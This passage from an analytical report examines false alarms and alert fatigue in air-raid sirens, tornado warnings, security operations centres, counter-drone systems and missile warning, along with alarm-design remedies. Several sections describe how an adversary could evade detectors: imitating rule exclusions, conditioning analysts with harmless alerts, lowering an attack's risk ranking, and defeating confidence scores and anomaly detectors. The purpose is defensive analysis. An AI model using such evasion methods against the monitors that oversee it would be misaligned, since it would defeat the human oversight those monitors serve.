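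The response partly recovered when people had a specific reason to expect an attack. The government sometimes added nationwide warnings based on intelligence, for example around Independence Day, and on those days people moved about 50% more after an alert than was usual for that stage of the war. The response measured from devices 275 kilometres from the front was about half as strong as from those right beside it. Tired people could evidently still respond, and an air-defence crew's response might recover in the same way if the crew were told to expect a raid.

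Nobody seems to have repeated the phone study for the later years of the war, but journalists report a similar pattern. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) describes some Ukrainians rushing to shelters while others, worn out after more than four years, ignore the sirens. According to Frontliner's *Getting used to war* (2026), people have become accustomed to alarms that end without explosions nearby. That would be closer to distrust than to fatigue, but the article gives no figures.

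Some of what looks like fatigue may also be a sensible decision to ignore an alert. Save the Children's *Children anxious, fearful after 4000 hours of air raid alarms* (2026) reports an average of about 4,000 hours under alert in four years, or nearly three hours a day. In July 2024 a single alert in Kharkiv lasted about 50 hours. In The Kyiv Independent's *Why some in Ukraine don't seek shelter during air raid alerts*, a resident said that anyone who went to the shelter for every siren might never leave it. Longer alerts are more burdensome to answer, so under the ideal operator's rule the danger has to be greater before answering is worthwhile. Some people check Telegram channels to see whether their own city is under threat before they decide. This works when the siren is for a jet that has just taken off, but a ballistic missile arrives too soon for them to check first.

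Too many true alarms can also lead authorities to change the rule for raising them. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia refuses to activate air raid sirens during attacks for absurd reasons* (2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, which has an interest in embarrassing Russia, that officials in occupied Crimea decided not to respond to every drone because constant sirens would keep the peninsula under alert for 22 hours a day. If the claim is true, Ukraine's drones weakened the warning system without causing false alarms.

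### Sirens in Israel

On the first day of Israel's 2026 war with Iran, the Home Front Command, which is responsible for civil defence, recorded more than 13,000 sirens across the country, and 9,093 on the second day, according to Ynet's *Want to take a shower?*. About four weeks later, 82% of 1,000 people surveyed said they always or usually went to a protected space when the siren sounded. Myers-JDC-Brookdale's *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public during Operation “Roaring Lion”* (2026) gives motivation and perceived risk as the main reasons for not going. These included fatigue, not going at night and thinking a hit was unlikely.

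False alarms are not among the listed reasons, which fits the Ukrainian result, though the survey may not have offered them as an answer. People with a protected room in their apartment or on their floor were more likely to use it, so convenience matters as well as belief. The survey was self-reported and conducted only once, so it cannot show whether the response had declined.

Israeli officials differ in how worried they are. A security source told Ynet that the biggest fear was that the public would grow more indifferent with each siren. A military official interviewed for The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens* saw no clear sign of a significant decline, and said that a hit nearby made people more alert again. She had a reason to sound confident, since she was also trying to protect public trust in the system.

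The same official said that the military had narrowed the areas it warned, partly to keep people believing the warnings and partly to keep schools and businesses open. Israel is now divided into about 1,700 warning zones. Smaller zones should reduce distrust and fatigue, because fewer people have to shelter from a missile that was never heading towards them. But if the predicted point of impact is wrong, people in danger are more likely to go unwarned. Changes to the system can also increase false alarms. The Jerusalem Post's *Why is the air force getting so many false rocket siren alarms?* reported a surge in them as the military adjusted its air defences.

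Ifrah (2026), in *Israel using AI to fine-tune air raid alert system*, reports that Israel has used AI to make its missile warnings more precise, but the official told The Media Line that the warning system did not yet use AI. Both could be right if the air force uses AI to track missiles and the official meant only the Home Front Command's system, which turns the air force's data into alerts.

In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system wrongly identified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people, who had by then lived through a year of almost daily missile alerts. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, including some who had not received the alert. Respondents remained largely willing to follow earthquake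 guidance. They tolerated false missile alerts considerably better than false earthquake alerts, perhaps because missiles were a danger they saw every week. A crew at war may likewise forgive more false alarms than a crew in peacetime. But the survey measured attitudes after one false earthquake alert, and behaviour after fifty could be very different.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings make it easier to separate distrust from fatigue, because most households receive only a few a year and each usually lasts less than an hour. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used records of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether false warnings lead to more casualties. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and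 injured between 14% and 32% more, with other factors in the model held constant.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such loss of response in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the share of false warnings in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the local false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter.

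Casualties are a more objective measure than survey answers, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone deciding whether to shelter. Places with many false warnings may also differ in other ways that affect survival. Lim and colleagues asked people directly about sheltering, but people may exaggerate how careful they are. Tornado deaths are also so rare that many of the extra deaths could come from a minority who had stopped responding to warnings and were too small a group for a survey to detect.

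Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false warnings were less likely to take protective action, although their impressions of the false alarm rate did not match the real one. People can grow less responsive after several uneventful warnings without knowing the rate. A modest cry-wolf effect therefore seems more likely than none. Its average size would understate the danger from an adversary, who can choose when to attack.

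### Security analysts and accumulated exclusions

Network security has the fullest records of machine alerts in the presence of real attackers. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) gives more detail on the security operations centre mentioned earlier, an office where analysts watch an organisation's networks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about one in 10,000 was linked to a true attack, or about two to 13 a day. Of all its alerts, 49% correctly identified activity that had a legitimate business reason.

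Another 27% of alerts, at least 6,000 a day, came from failed attacks. These were not false alarms, because the attacks were real, but an analyst who sees thousands of them learns that an alert seldom requires action. Attackers can therefore unintentionally condition analysts by trying many targets, and analysts may then fail to act on a successful intrusion that begins like the failed ones.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who worked in such centres and interviews with 21 analysts. Some analysts estimated that close to 99% of alarms were false positives. Many of the alarms had correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation, which analysts often recognised from their knowledge of the organisation. Ndichu and colleagues cite the study for analysts' ways of coping, such as suppressing whole groups of alerts, skimming by severity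 and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. Participants in the intrusion-alert experiments could not take these shortcuts because they had to judge every alert. An intruder who knows about them has good reason to make an attack look unimportant. The interviews cannot show how many real attacks analysts missed by taking these shortcuts.

Analysts' decisions about false alarms can stay in effect after they leave the job. When a rule keeps raising false alarms, somebody usually adds an exclusion, a line that prevents the rule from raising an alert in a particular circumstance. For example, one rule raises an alert when a program reads the part of Windows memory that holds login credentials. In November 2021 a maintainer excluded an ordinary Windows program from this rule because the program was causing false positives.

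Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced such changes through nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products draw on. Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 90% of exclusions were still in force after a year and 87% after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that alone covered a particular method of attack, where a blind spot matters most.

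Maintainers mentioned things like false positives or noise in 31% of the notes that accompanied new exclusions, compared with 3% for other revisions, so false alarms clearly prompted many of the exclusions. The counts are less certain because Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used a program to identify exclusions. One person checked a sample by hand and confirmed 83% of those that could be judged.

They suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exclusion removes the alarms that would prompt a review. They did not test this, but it fits the timing of removals, since about three-quarters of the exclusions that maintainers did remove were gone within a year.

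An exclusion is a more precise response to false alarms than the cry-wolf effect. A maintainer who silences the alarms from a backup program still answers the rule's other alarms. This works well as long as the excluded activity stays harmless, but an intruder may be able to imitate it. Among exclusions that name a file or folder, an intruder without special privileges could satisfy 64% just by giving a program the right name. The exclusion for the credentials rule is safer because it specifies a protected system folder. The collection is public, so anyone can look up which exclusions are easy to imitate.

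An adversary could also try to create an exclusion by setting off a rule with harmless activity every day until somebody silences it. On the SigmaHQ figures, the blind spot would have about a 90% chance of lasting a year, the persistence assumed in the earlier example of an attacker who does best to wait for high stakes. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observed no adversary doing this, and the rules an organisation runs may change faster than a public collection. But their study shows that a response to false alarms can last for years, whereas the laboratory experiments lasted minutes or hours.

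Exclusions in written rules are at least listed where someone can read them, but a blind spot that a learned detector acquires through retraining is spread across its internal parameters, so developers would have to test for it. AI can also screen alerts before analysts see them. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of this and related uses, but only a few had evidence from working operations centres. They also found persistent gaps in researchers' testing of these tools against adversaries.

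### Counter-drone systems

Systems that use AI to tell drones from birds and aircraft are probably the closest thing in daily use to an AI warning system for air attack. No armed force, government or manufacturer appears to have published a false alarm rate for any of these systems in service in 2025 or 2026.

Successes and isolated embarrassments are more likely to become public than false-alarm rates. Ukraine's Sky Fortress, for example, is a network of thousands of microphones that detects drones by their sound. In July 2024 General James Hecker, who commanded American air forces in Europe, said that it had helped Ukrainian gun crews shoot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack. He gave no figure for how often it had sent crews false alarms.

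In February 2026 American news organisations, citing unnamed officials, reported that border officers in Texas had fired an anti-drone laser at what turned out to be a party balloon. It is unclear whether software or a person made the mistake. It is also not known how many balloons and birds the same equipment had correctly ignored, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the incident.

A manufacturer's accuracy figure would not be enough to calculate the share of alarms that are false either, because that share also depends on how many birds and hostile drones a base encounters. The calculation would require the base's own logs, which armed forces have good reason to keep secret because an adversary could learn from them what fools the detector. An adversary can still find out some of this by releasing balloons near the fence and watching how the guards react.

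## Design trials: graded alarms and calibrated confidence

A yes-or-no alarm sounds the same siren for a detector score just above the threshold as for a very high one, although the high score is much more likely to come from an attack. A likelihood alarm shows this difference by using two or more thresholds, for example to give an amber warning for moderate scores and a red alarm for high ones.

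In the earlier worked example, a system monitored 10,000 events, ten of them attacks, and 8.7% of its alarms were true. Suppose engineers use its existing threshold for amber warnings and add a red alarm at the best setting calculated in that example.

| Grade | True | False | Share that are true (PPV) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 8.2 | 11.7 | about 41% |
| Amber | 1.3 | 88.2 | under 2% |

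At the 6.25% cutoff used before, the operator should answer red alarms and ignore amber warnings. She would miss 1.3 more attacks than if she answered everything, but avoid 88 wasted responses. Grading also makes it harder for an adversary to discredit the alarms. With only one kind of alarm, 43 extra false alarms were enough to make ignoring them all the right choice. With two grades, the adversary would need about 110 imitations that trigger red alarms to do the same, and weaker imitations would not make red alarms any less credible.

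### Trials of graded alarms

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms, which indicate how likely a signal is. People did a tracking task while watching a four-part numerical display for a signal, and a simulated monitoring system provided the alarms. The researchers concluded that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. But only four people took part, and likelihood alarms worked better than yes-or-no alarms only when the workload was high.

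Researchers in Berlin published a larger trial in 2014, in which 60 people ran the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Half of them had a plain red alarm, and the other half had the same alerts divided into red and amber. In each group, half the participants could check a container before deciding whether to repair it. Of the 16 red alarms in the graded version, 14 were true. The system's settings imply that about 15 of the 52 amber warnings were true.

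| | Plain alarm | Graded: red | Graded: amber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts per 100 containers | 68 | 16 | 52 |
| Repaired, when checking was impossible | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without checking, when checking was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

The cry-wolf effect had shifted to the amber warnings. When people could not check the alerts, those with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions. The researchers wrote that both misses and unnecessary repairs had fallen, but the response rates they reported suggest that almost all the improvement was in unnecessary repairs. Participants could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, so at the rates in the table, people with the plain alarm would have repaired about 19 of the 29 faulty containers that set off an alert, and people with graded alarms about 18 or 19. Unnecessary repairs would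 have fallen from about 26 to 13 or 14. That improvement would matter more to a factory manager than to an air-defence commander, who cares most about misses.

People with graded alarms also completed more chemical orders, whether or not they could check the alarms. When they could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, so the benefit of grading was that it left more time for other work.

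More grades do not necessarily help. In a later Berlin experiment with 59 students, 14 used a system with four stages (silence, two grades of warning and an alarm), and many of them in effect treated it as a yes-or-no alarm. Ten each ignored at least 90% of the lower warnings, although 18% of those warnings were true. Half of the 14 each responded to at least 90% of the higher warnings, as if they were alarms.

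In that experiment, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold did best, and its alarms were correct 69% of the time. Judging by its settings, it failed to detect about eight of every 30 faults, while a lenient plain alarm failed to detect about one. Yet students using the stricter alarm missed the fewest faults because they followed its alarms. Students with red and amber alerts missed slightly more faults than those with the lenient plain alarm, but the difference was not significant. This fits the estimate that grading mainly prevents unnecessary responses.

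### What calibration means

A colour can show that one alarm is more likely to be true than another, but not how likely each is. A stated probability shows this if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 alarms marked 70% are true. The table uses invented figures to compare a calibrated detector with an overconfident one.

| Confidence shown | Number of alarms | True alarms if calibrated | True alarms if overconfident |
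| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 22 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 45 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 |

To measure calibration error, engineers usually group past alarms by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and outcome:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |cₖ − tₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of alarms in group k, N is the total number, cₖ is the group's average confidence and tₖ is the share that were true. The overconfident detector's gaps are 6, 18, 25 and 20 percentage points, so its calibration error is about 17 points.

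If the system in the worked example gave every alarm an 8.7% probability of being an attack, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would not know which alarms to take more seriously. For this reason researchers also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an attack and 0 for no attack. It penalises both bad calibration and a failure to separate attacks from harmless events.

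Measuring calibration requires many alarms whose outcomes are known. Even if 70 of 100 alarms marked 70% turn out to be true, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. A unit that gets one such alarm a month would need more than eight years to collect 100. In peacetime it might never see a true one, so engineers would have to calibrate the system on data from exercises or other countries' wars.

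### Why a neural network's score can mislead

A neural network's outputs often look like probabilities because its last step converts scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. But that step doesn't ensure that answers given 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the numbers it gives to the right answers. Once the network classifies nearly all the training examples correctly, more confidence still improves its training result, even if its accuracy on new examples does not rise.

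Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University showed in 2017 that modern image classifiers were often badly overconfident. They found a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides all the network's scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the number using examples that the network did not train on. In one of the Cornell tests, this reduced the calibration error from about 17 percentage points to about 1.

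The repair depends on new data resembling the examples used to choose that number. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google gave classifiers increasingly distorted inputs and found that calibration got worse as the distortion increased, even after temperature scaling. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better, but calibration still got worse. A new kind of input is harder still, because a standard classifier has to divide its confidence among the categories it knows. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) warn in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* that current target classifiers perform poorly in complex surroundings that training data cannot fully represent, a description that fits battlefields.

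### Stating a probability

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether honestly stated probabilities reduce the cry-wolf effect. Participants decided, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting was expensive, but untreated roads brought a larger penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm, and also gave some participants the probability of freezing.

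More false alarms reduced trust and compliance. The effect was moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, which reports 354 participants. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change compliance or decision quality, but adding a probability to the warning improved both. This is encouraging for designers, who can add a probability without raising the alarm threshold and missing more real events. However, the press release, PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), applies the result to the public's response to severe storms, which is a large extrapolation from a road-salting game.

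Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested the effects of probabilities and advice separately. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid to be safe or risked losing 100 tokens. The probability of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%. For half of the 240 students in the first study, safety cost 75 tokens, so paying was worthwhile only when the probability was above 75%. Taking the risk was therefore the sensible default, and a forecast above 75% worked like an alarm. Different groups saw the probability, a plain recommendation, both or neither.

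Students who saw the probability were more likely to abandon the default when they should. Plain recommendations were better at keeping students to the default when that was right, but a recommendation to abandon it was more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Bolton and Katok attribute this vulnerability to the recommendation's false certainty. Showing both the probability and the recommendation captured most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up study, Bolton and Katok found little evidence that explaining how they derived the recommendations could replace showing the probability.

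These results suggest that a warning display should show both a probability and a recommended action. But the probabilities in the game were large and perfectly calibrated, since the game used them to generate the outcomes. In the doctoral dissertation *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) notes that people sometimes treat probabilities near zero as no risk. They also tend to judge an event less likely when they learn its probability from experience than when someone tells them. An alarm marked "3%" could warrant a response if a missed attack would be disastrous, yet a crew that has seen a hundred such alarms without an attack may treat it as an all-clear.

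### Trials in combat identification

Researchers have also tested reliability information in simulated combat. In one kind of identification aid, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the aid shows "unknown". The target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, as the Tornado's probably had in 2003.

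Canadian researchers tested a simulated aid of this kind on 24 people in 2009. They varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to identify a target as hostile more appropriately as the reliability changed. In 2011 Heather Neyedli and colleagues compared ways of continuously displaying the aid's reliability. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the target's identity and the reliability appeared in one display than when they appeared separately. They also told friend from enemy better with a random mesh pattern than with a pie chart.

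In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, the Canadian defence researcher Justin Hollands described trials of an automatic target detector. Before each trial, the researchers told the participating soldier how reliable the detector was and how likely it was to detect a soldier as opposed to a civilian. Participants who knew the detector had a bias toward soldiers or civilians were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias. Such a briefing helps only while it is accurate, and an enemy can make it out of date by changing uniforms or tactics.

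*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a trial in which twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification system. The system was right either every time or 60% of the time, and the soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the system's reliability significantly affected the results, but the trial did not compare ways of telling soldiers how reliable the system was.

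Gardony and colleagues tested uncertainty displays on 36 active-duty American soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results of 29 of them. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier, who had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy. In one condition, the headset drew only a box around the figure. In the others, it added a bar or a row of ten dots showing the estimated probability that the figure was an enemy. The estimate became more accurate as the figure came closer.

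Neither display made much difference to the overall error rate. The clearest change involved distant figures whose camouflage was easy to classify. With only the box, about 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" verdicts on these figures were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" verdicts, apparently because they called someone an enemy only when they were fairly sure. With the dots, 33% of "enemy" verdicts were wrong, close to the 37% for "friendly" verdicts. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the display when the target was hard to see. The estimates are imprecise, but if the change is real, the dots made the soldiers less cautious about calling someone an enemy, and that caution protects friendly troops. A radar crew can see even less than these soldiers could, so it might rely more on a displayed probability.

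### Confidence and risk scores for security analysts

Recent work on network security has mostly tested software without any analysts. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated three ways of using a detector's confidence. The first was to investigate every alert with a raw score of at least 0.5. The second used a cutoff of 0.7, to represent analysts who act only when the software seems very confident. The third used calibrated probabilities and a cutoff of about 9%, which the operator's rule gives if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

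In the simulation, the 70% cutoff significantly increased missed attacks, and the third method reduced the total harm from errors by orders of magnitude. But lowering a cutoff from 70% to 9% will catch more attacks with almost any detector, so the comparison does not show how much calibration contributed. Chowdhury and Tanvir also added a safety rule that has analysts investigate uncertain alerts, those with probabilities between 45% and 55%, even below the cutoff. This rule has no effect with a 9% cutoff, because those alerts are already above it. The paper also includes a plan for a study with people.

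Another problem is that more than half the records in that benchmark are attacks, whereas in the large operations centre described earlier only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. If half of all events are attacks and an alert has a calibrated probability of 70%, the evidence favours an attack by 7 to 3. If only one event in 10,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives a probability of about one in 4,300. A detector that was well calibrated on the benchmark would therefore give analysts at the operations centre probabilities that were far too high unless engineers adjusted it.

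Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, studied risk-based alerting, which ranks alerts without needing a probability. It gives an alert a higher score if, for example, many other alerts have recently affected the same computer. A crashing document reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but together they suggest that someone has broken in. Companies had reported large benefits, with one reporting that its share of true alerts rose from about 7% to 33%, but nobody had tested the method systematically.

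The researchers combined five signs of risk: the severity of the rule that raised the alert, the number of nearby alerts, their variety, their rarity and whether they lacked a regular rhythm. They tested the combination on eight sets of alerts, one from a company network and the rest from test environments. To measure how well the alerts were ranked, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen true alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. This probability averaged 0.92 for the combination and 0.72 for severity alone, while random order would give 0.5.

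This is a large improvement, but analysts may still have a lot of work. If there are 10,000 false alerts for each true one, a value of 0.92 means that an average of 800 false alerts rank ahead of the true one, compared with 2,800 when alerts are ranked by severity. Uetz and colleagues did not test whether analysts using the ranking become less tired or catch more attacks.

### Confidence against an adversary

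In the trials with people, nobody tried to falsify the confidence shown, but a real adversary can, because inputs that fool a neural network can also receive high confidence. In 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues produced images that meant nothing to people but that networks classified as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that an attacker can also make a network more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones without changing the answers. These attacks weaken any remedy that relies on the confidence score, including Rusert's check against RedHerring. Both teams worked with digital images, not real sensors.

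An adversary can also ruin calibration without touching the software. Suppose that 70 of every 100 alarms marked 70% are true, and the adversary adds 130 imitations that get the same score. The display still shows 70%, but only 70 of the 230 alarms, or 30%, are now true. Because 30% is above the 6.25% cutoff, the operator should still answer them, and the adversary would need more than a thousand imitations to change that. But a crew that notices the displayed figure is 40 percentage points too high may stop believing any of the figures.

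Engineers can respond by recalibrating the system on recent alarms. If nothing but the base rate has changed, they can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule, as in the benchmark example. Marco Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 that estimates the new base rate from the detector's scores, before anyone knows which alarms were true. It assumes that attacks and harmless events each look the same as before. An adversary who introduces a new kind of harmless event breaks that assumption, and engineers then need recent alarms with known outcomes to recalibrate.

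Even successful recalibration can help the adversary. After the 130 imitations, a recalibrated display would show 30%, and after enough further imitations it would show 5%. It would then show 5% for a real attack too. That figure would accurately summarize past alarms, but the software would be discounting the alarm much as a tired crew would. Recalibrating less often would delay this but leave the displayed figures wrong for longer.

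An attacker can also exploit low-grade alarms. Most of the Berlin students with the four-stage system ignored its lowest warnings, and in the worked example an ideal operator ignores amber. An attacker who can make a real raid look weak enough for amber therefore doesn't need to discredit the red alarms. Risk-based ranking has a similar weakness, because it treats rare and irregular alerts as more dangerous. An intruder who causes the same harmless alert every morning makes it common and regular, so a later attack that sets off the same rule may start lower in the ranking. Uetz and colleagues' other signs of risk could still reveal the attack if it also sets off several different rules on one computer. The intruder could then draw the analysts away by causing a varied burst of alerts on another computer.

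Engineers can also add a separate warning that an input is unlike the training data, so the operator knows the displayed probability may not apply. A single confidence score cannot show this. Such warnings can work fairly well on inputs that are unusual by accident, but they have done much worse against deliberate attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs and defeated all ten with attacks designed to evade them.

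The new warning can raise false alarms too, and an adversary can cause them deliberately by sending harmless but odd-looking objects. Crews might then learn to ignore the warning. Treating unfamiliar objects as probably harmless would also be a mistake, since a new weapon or tactic is unfamiliar when first used. The safest response is to check a different sensor, because recalculating the same detector's confidence cannot recover information missing from its input.

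## Procedures: thresholds, independent checks and human decision

How sure a crew must be of an attack before it acts depends on the step it is considering. Under the operator's rule, a step is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds 1/(1 + r), where r is how many times worse it is to omit the step in a real attack than to take it in a false alarm. Checking a second radar screen wastes very little, so r might be 1,000, and a probability of 0.1% is enough. Readying the launchers is more disruptive, and with the ratio of 15 from the earlier example, the threshold is 6.25%. Shooting at what may be an airliner could be as bad as letting a bomber through, in which case r is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If the crew used one threshold for all these steps, a low one would lead it to fire at airliners, and a high one would delay readying the launchers until it was too late.

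American forces already apply two standards to missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which commands the country's nuclear forces. Regional commanders want to hear about short-range missiles at once and accept more false reports, since their troops mainly use the warning to take cover. Warning of a nuclear attack on the United States has to be unambiguous, because a president might retaliate. The same infrared satellites feed both kinds of warning. The reason for the two standards still holds, though the instruction may have changed since 2011.

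### Stages and the time they take

A staged procedure gives each response its own threshold. Weak evidence only prompts a check, stronger evidence raises readiness, and the crew may use force only after confirming the attack. The table applies this procedure to an aircraft approaching at 900 km/h, using invented times.

| Stage | Probability needed | What the crew does | Time | Distance flown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
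| Check | 0.1% | Compares the track with a second sensor | 30 seconds | 7.5 km |
| Readiness | 6.25% | Calls the commander, mans the launchers, sends others to shelter | 2 minutes | 30 km |
| Force | 50% | Confirms with a different kind of sensor, gets permission, fires | 90 seconds | 22.5 km |

The whole sequence takes four minutes, in which the aircraft covers 60 km. If the radar first detects it 200 km away, that is enough time. But a low-flying cruise missile may not rise above the radar's horizon until it is 40 km away, which leaves 160 seconds at the same speed. The crew could man the launchers while the check is still under way and stand down if it finds nothing. But weak evidence would then be enough to raise readiness, and an adversary who can produce it could make the crew man the launchers repeatedly.

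Darwin had time for the first two stages. The officers could have ordered men off the ships at the pier while still arguing about the P-40s, since that order would have required little certainty.

NORAD's three kinds of conference formed a staged scheme that filtered well. In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held 3,850 display conferences but only four threat assessment conferences. Hart and Goldwater list the causes of those four: an old rocket body falling out of orbit, the training data of November 1979, a Soviet training launch and the faulty chip. Odom (1980) wrote in a White House memorandum, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that launches from that Soviet site were not unusual. The training launch went to the second stage because the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

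Stages can also continue after the reason for them has gone. On 3 June 1980 the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. Calling the conference set off a routine in which the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed there was no threat.

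Crises strain the lower stages most. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Barrett notes that in calm periods officers can take as long as they need to resolve a weak alarm. In a crisis, leaders may have to make a launch decision before the officers have finished, so an unresolved weak alarm counts as a stronger one. Suppose a system gets twelve weak alarms a day, and one in twenty takes longer to resolve than leaders can wait. About four a week would then reach leaders unresolved, with no change in the sensors. An adversary could increase that number by causing weak alarms that take a long time to explain, without having to imitate an attack well.

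Safeguards may also be weaker in a crisis. In peacetime, the instruction that Hayes examined requires operators to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a regional missile report goes out. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one action.

### Independent confirmation

R. V. Jones, Britain's wartime head of scientific intelligence, argued in a 1957 essay on practical jokes that a fake is much easier to detect through several different channels at once. A hoaxer on the telephone only has to imitate a voice. The strips of metal foil that bombers dropped to confuse radar worked best when the defenders had only radar, all on one frequency. The most successful naval mines exploded only when they detected a ship's magnetism, sound and water pressure together, so a decoy would have to closely resemble a real ship to set one off.

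American nuclear warning applies the same principle, called "dual phenomenology". Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so waiting for the radars uses only part of the available time. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast leaves much less time. Two infrared satellites viewing from different angles would locate a launch more accurately than one, but they are a weaker check than a satellite paired with a radar, because both would detect the heat of an oil fire.

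Suppose, as in the worked example, that each of two sensors catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless events. If their errors are independent, the probability that both flag the same harmless event is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The table shows the effect on alarms raised by both sensors, for 10 attacks and 9,990 ordinary harmless events.

| Situation | True | False | Share that are true |
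| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor alone | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Two sensors, and one harmless event in 1,000 sets off both | 9.0 | 10.8 | 46% |
| Two sensors, independent errors, plus 100 staged events that fool both | 9.0 | 101 | 8% |

If the sensors' errors are independent, agreement between them easily justifies force at the 50% cutoff. But a shared cause of error that affects only one event in 1,000 is enough to bring the probability that the threat is real below 50%, even though each sensor is as accurate as before. A coordinated deception of the sensors removes nearly all the benefit of requiring them to agree, but it is harder to carry out than fooling the radar alone. An adversary who can fool only the radar produces about one false agreement in 100 attempts.

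Separate warnings do sometimes share a cause. Barrett notes that using two kinds of sensor doesn't protect against errors that arise elsewhere, such as the faulty chip of 1980, or against harmless events that look like a launch to both. A test missile, for example, is both hot and in flight. The CIA's researchers on deception warned that more channels make a deception harder, but that a deceiver who controls several of them is more likely to be believed, a problem they called Jones's dilemma.

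Requiring sensors to agree also gives an adversary a reason to blind one of them. If a crew may act only when both radar and satellites indicate an attack, jamming the radar prevents the crew from acting on anything the satellites detect. The procedure therefore has to state what a crew may do when one source is missing. Letting the crew raise readiness but not use force seems the natural answer. For cruise missiles and bombers, there may be no good second source, because they give off far less heat for satellites to detect than ballistic missiles do.

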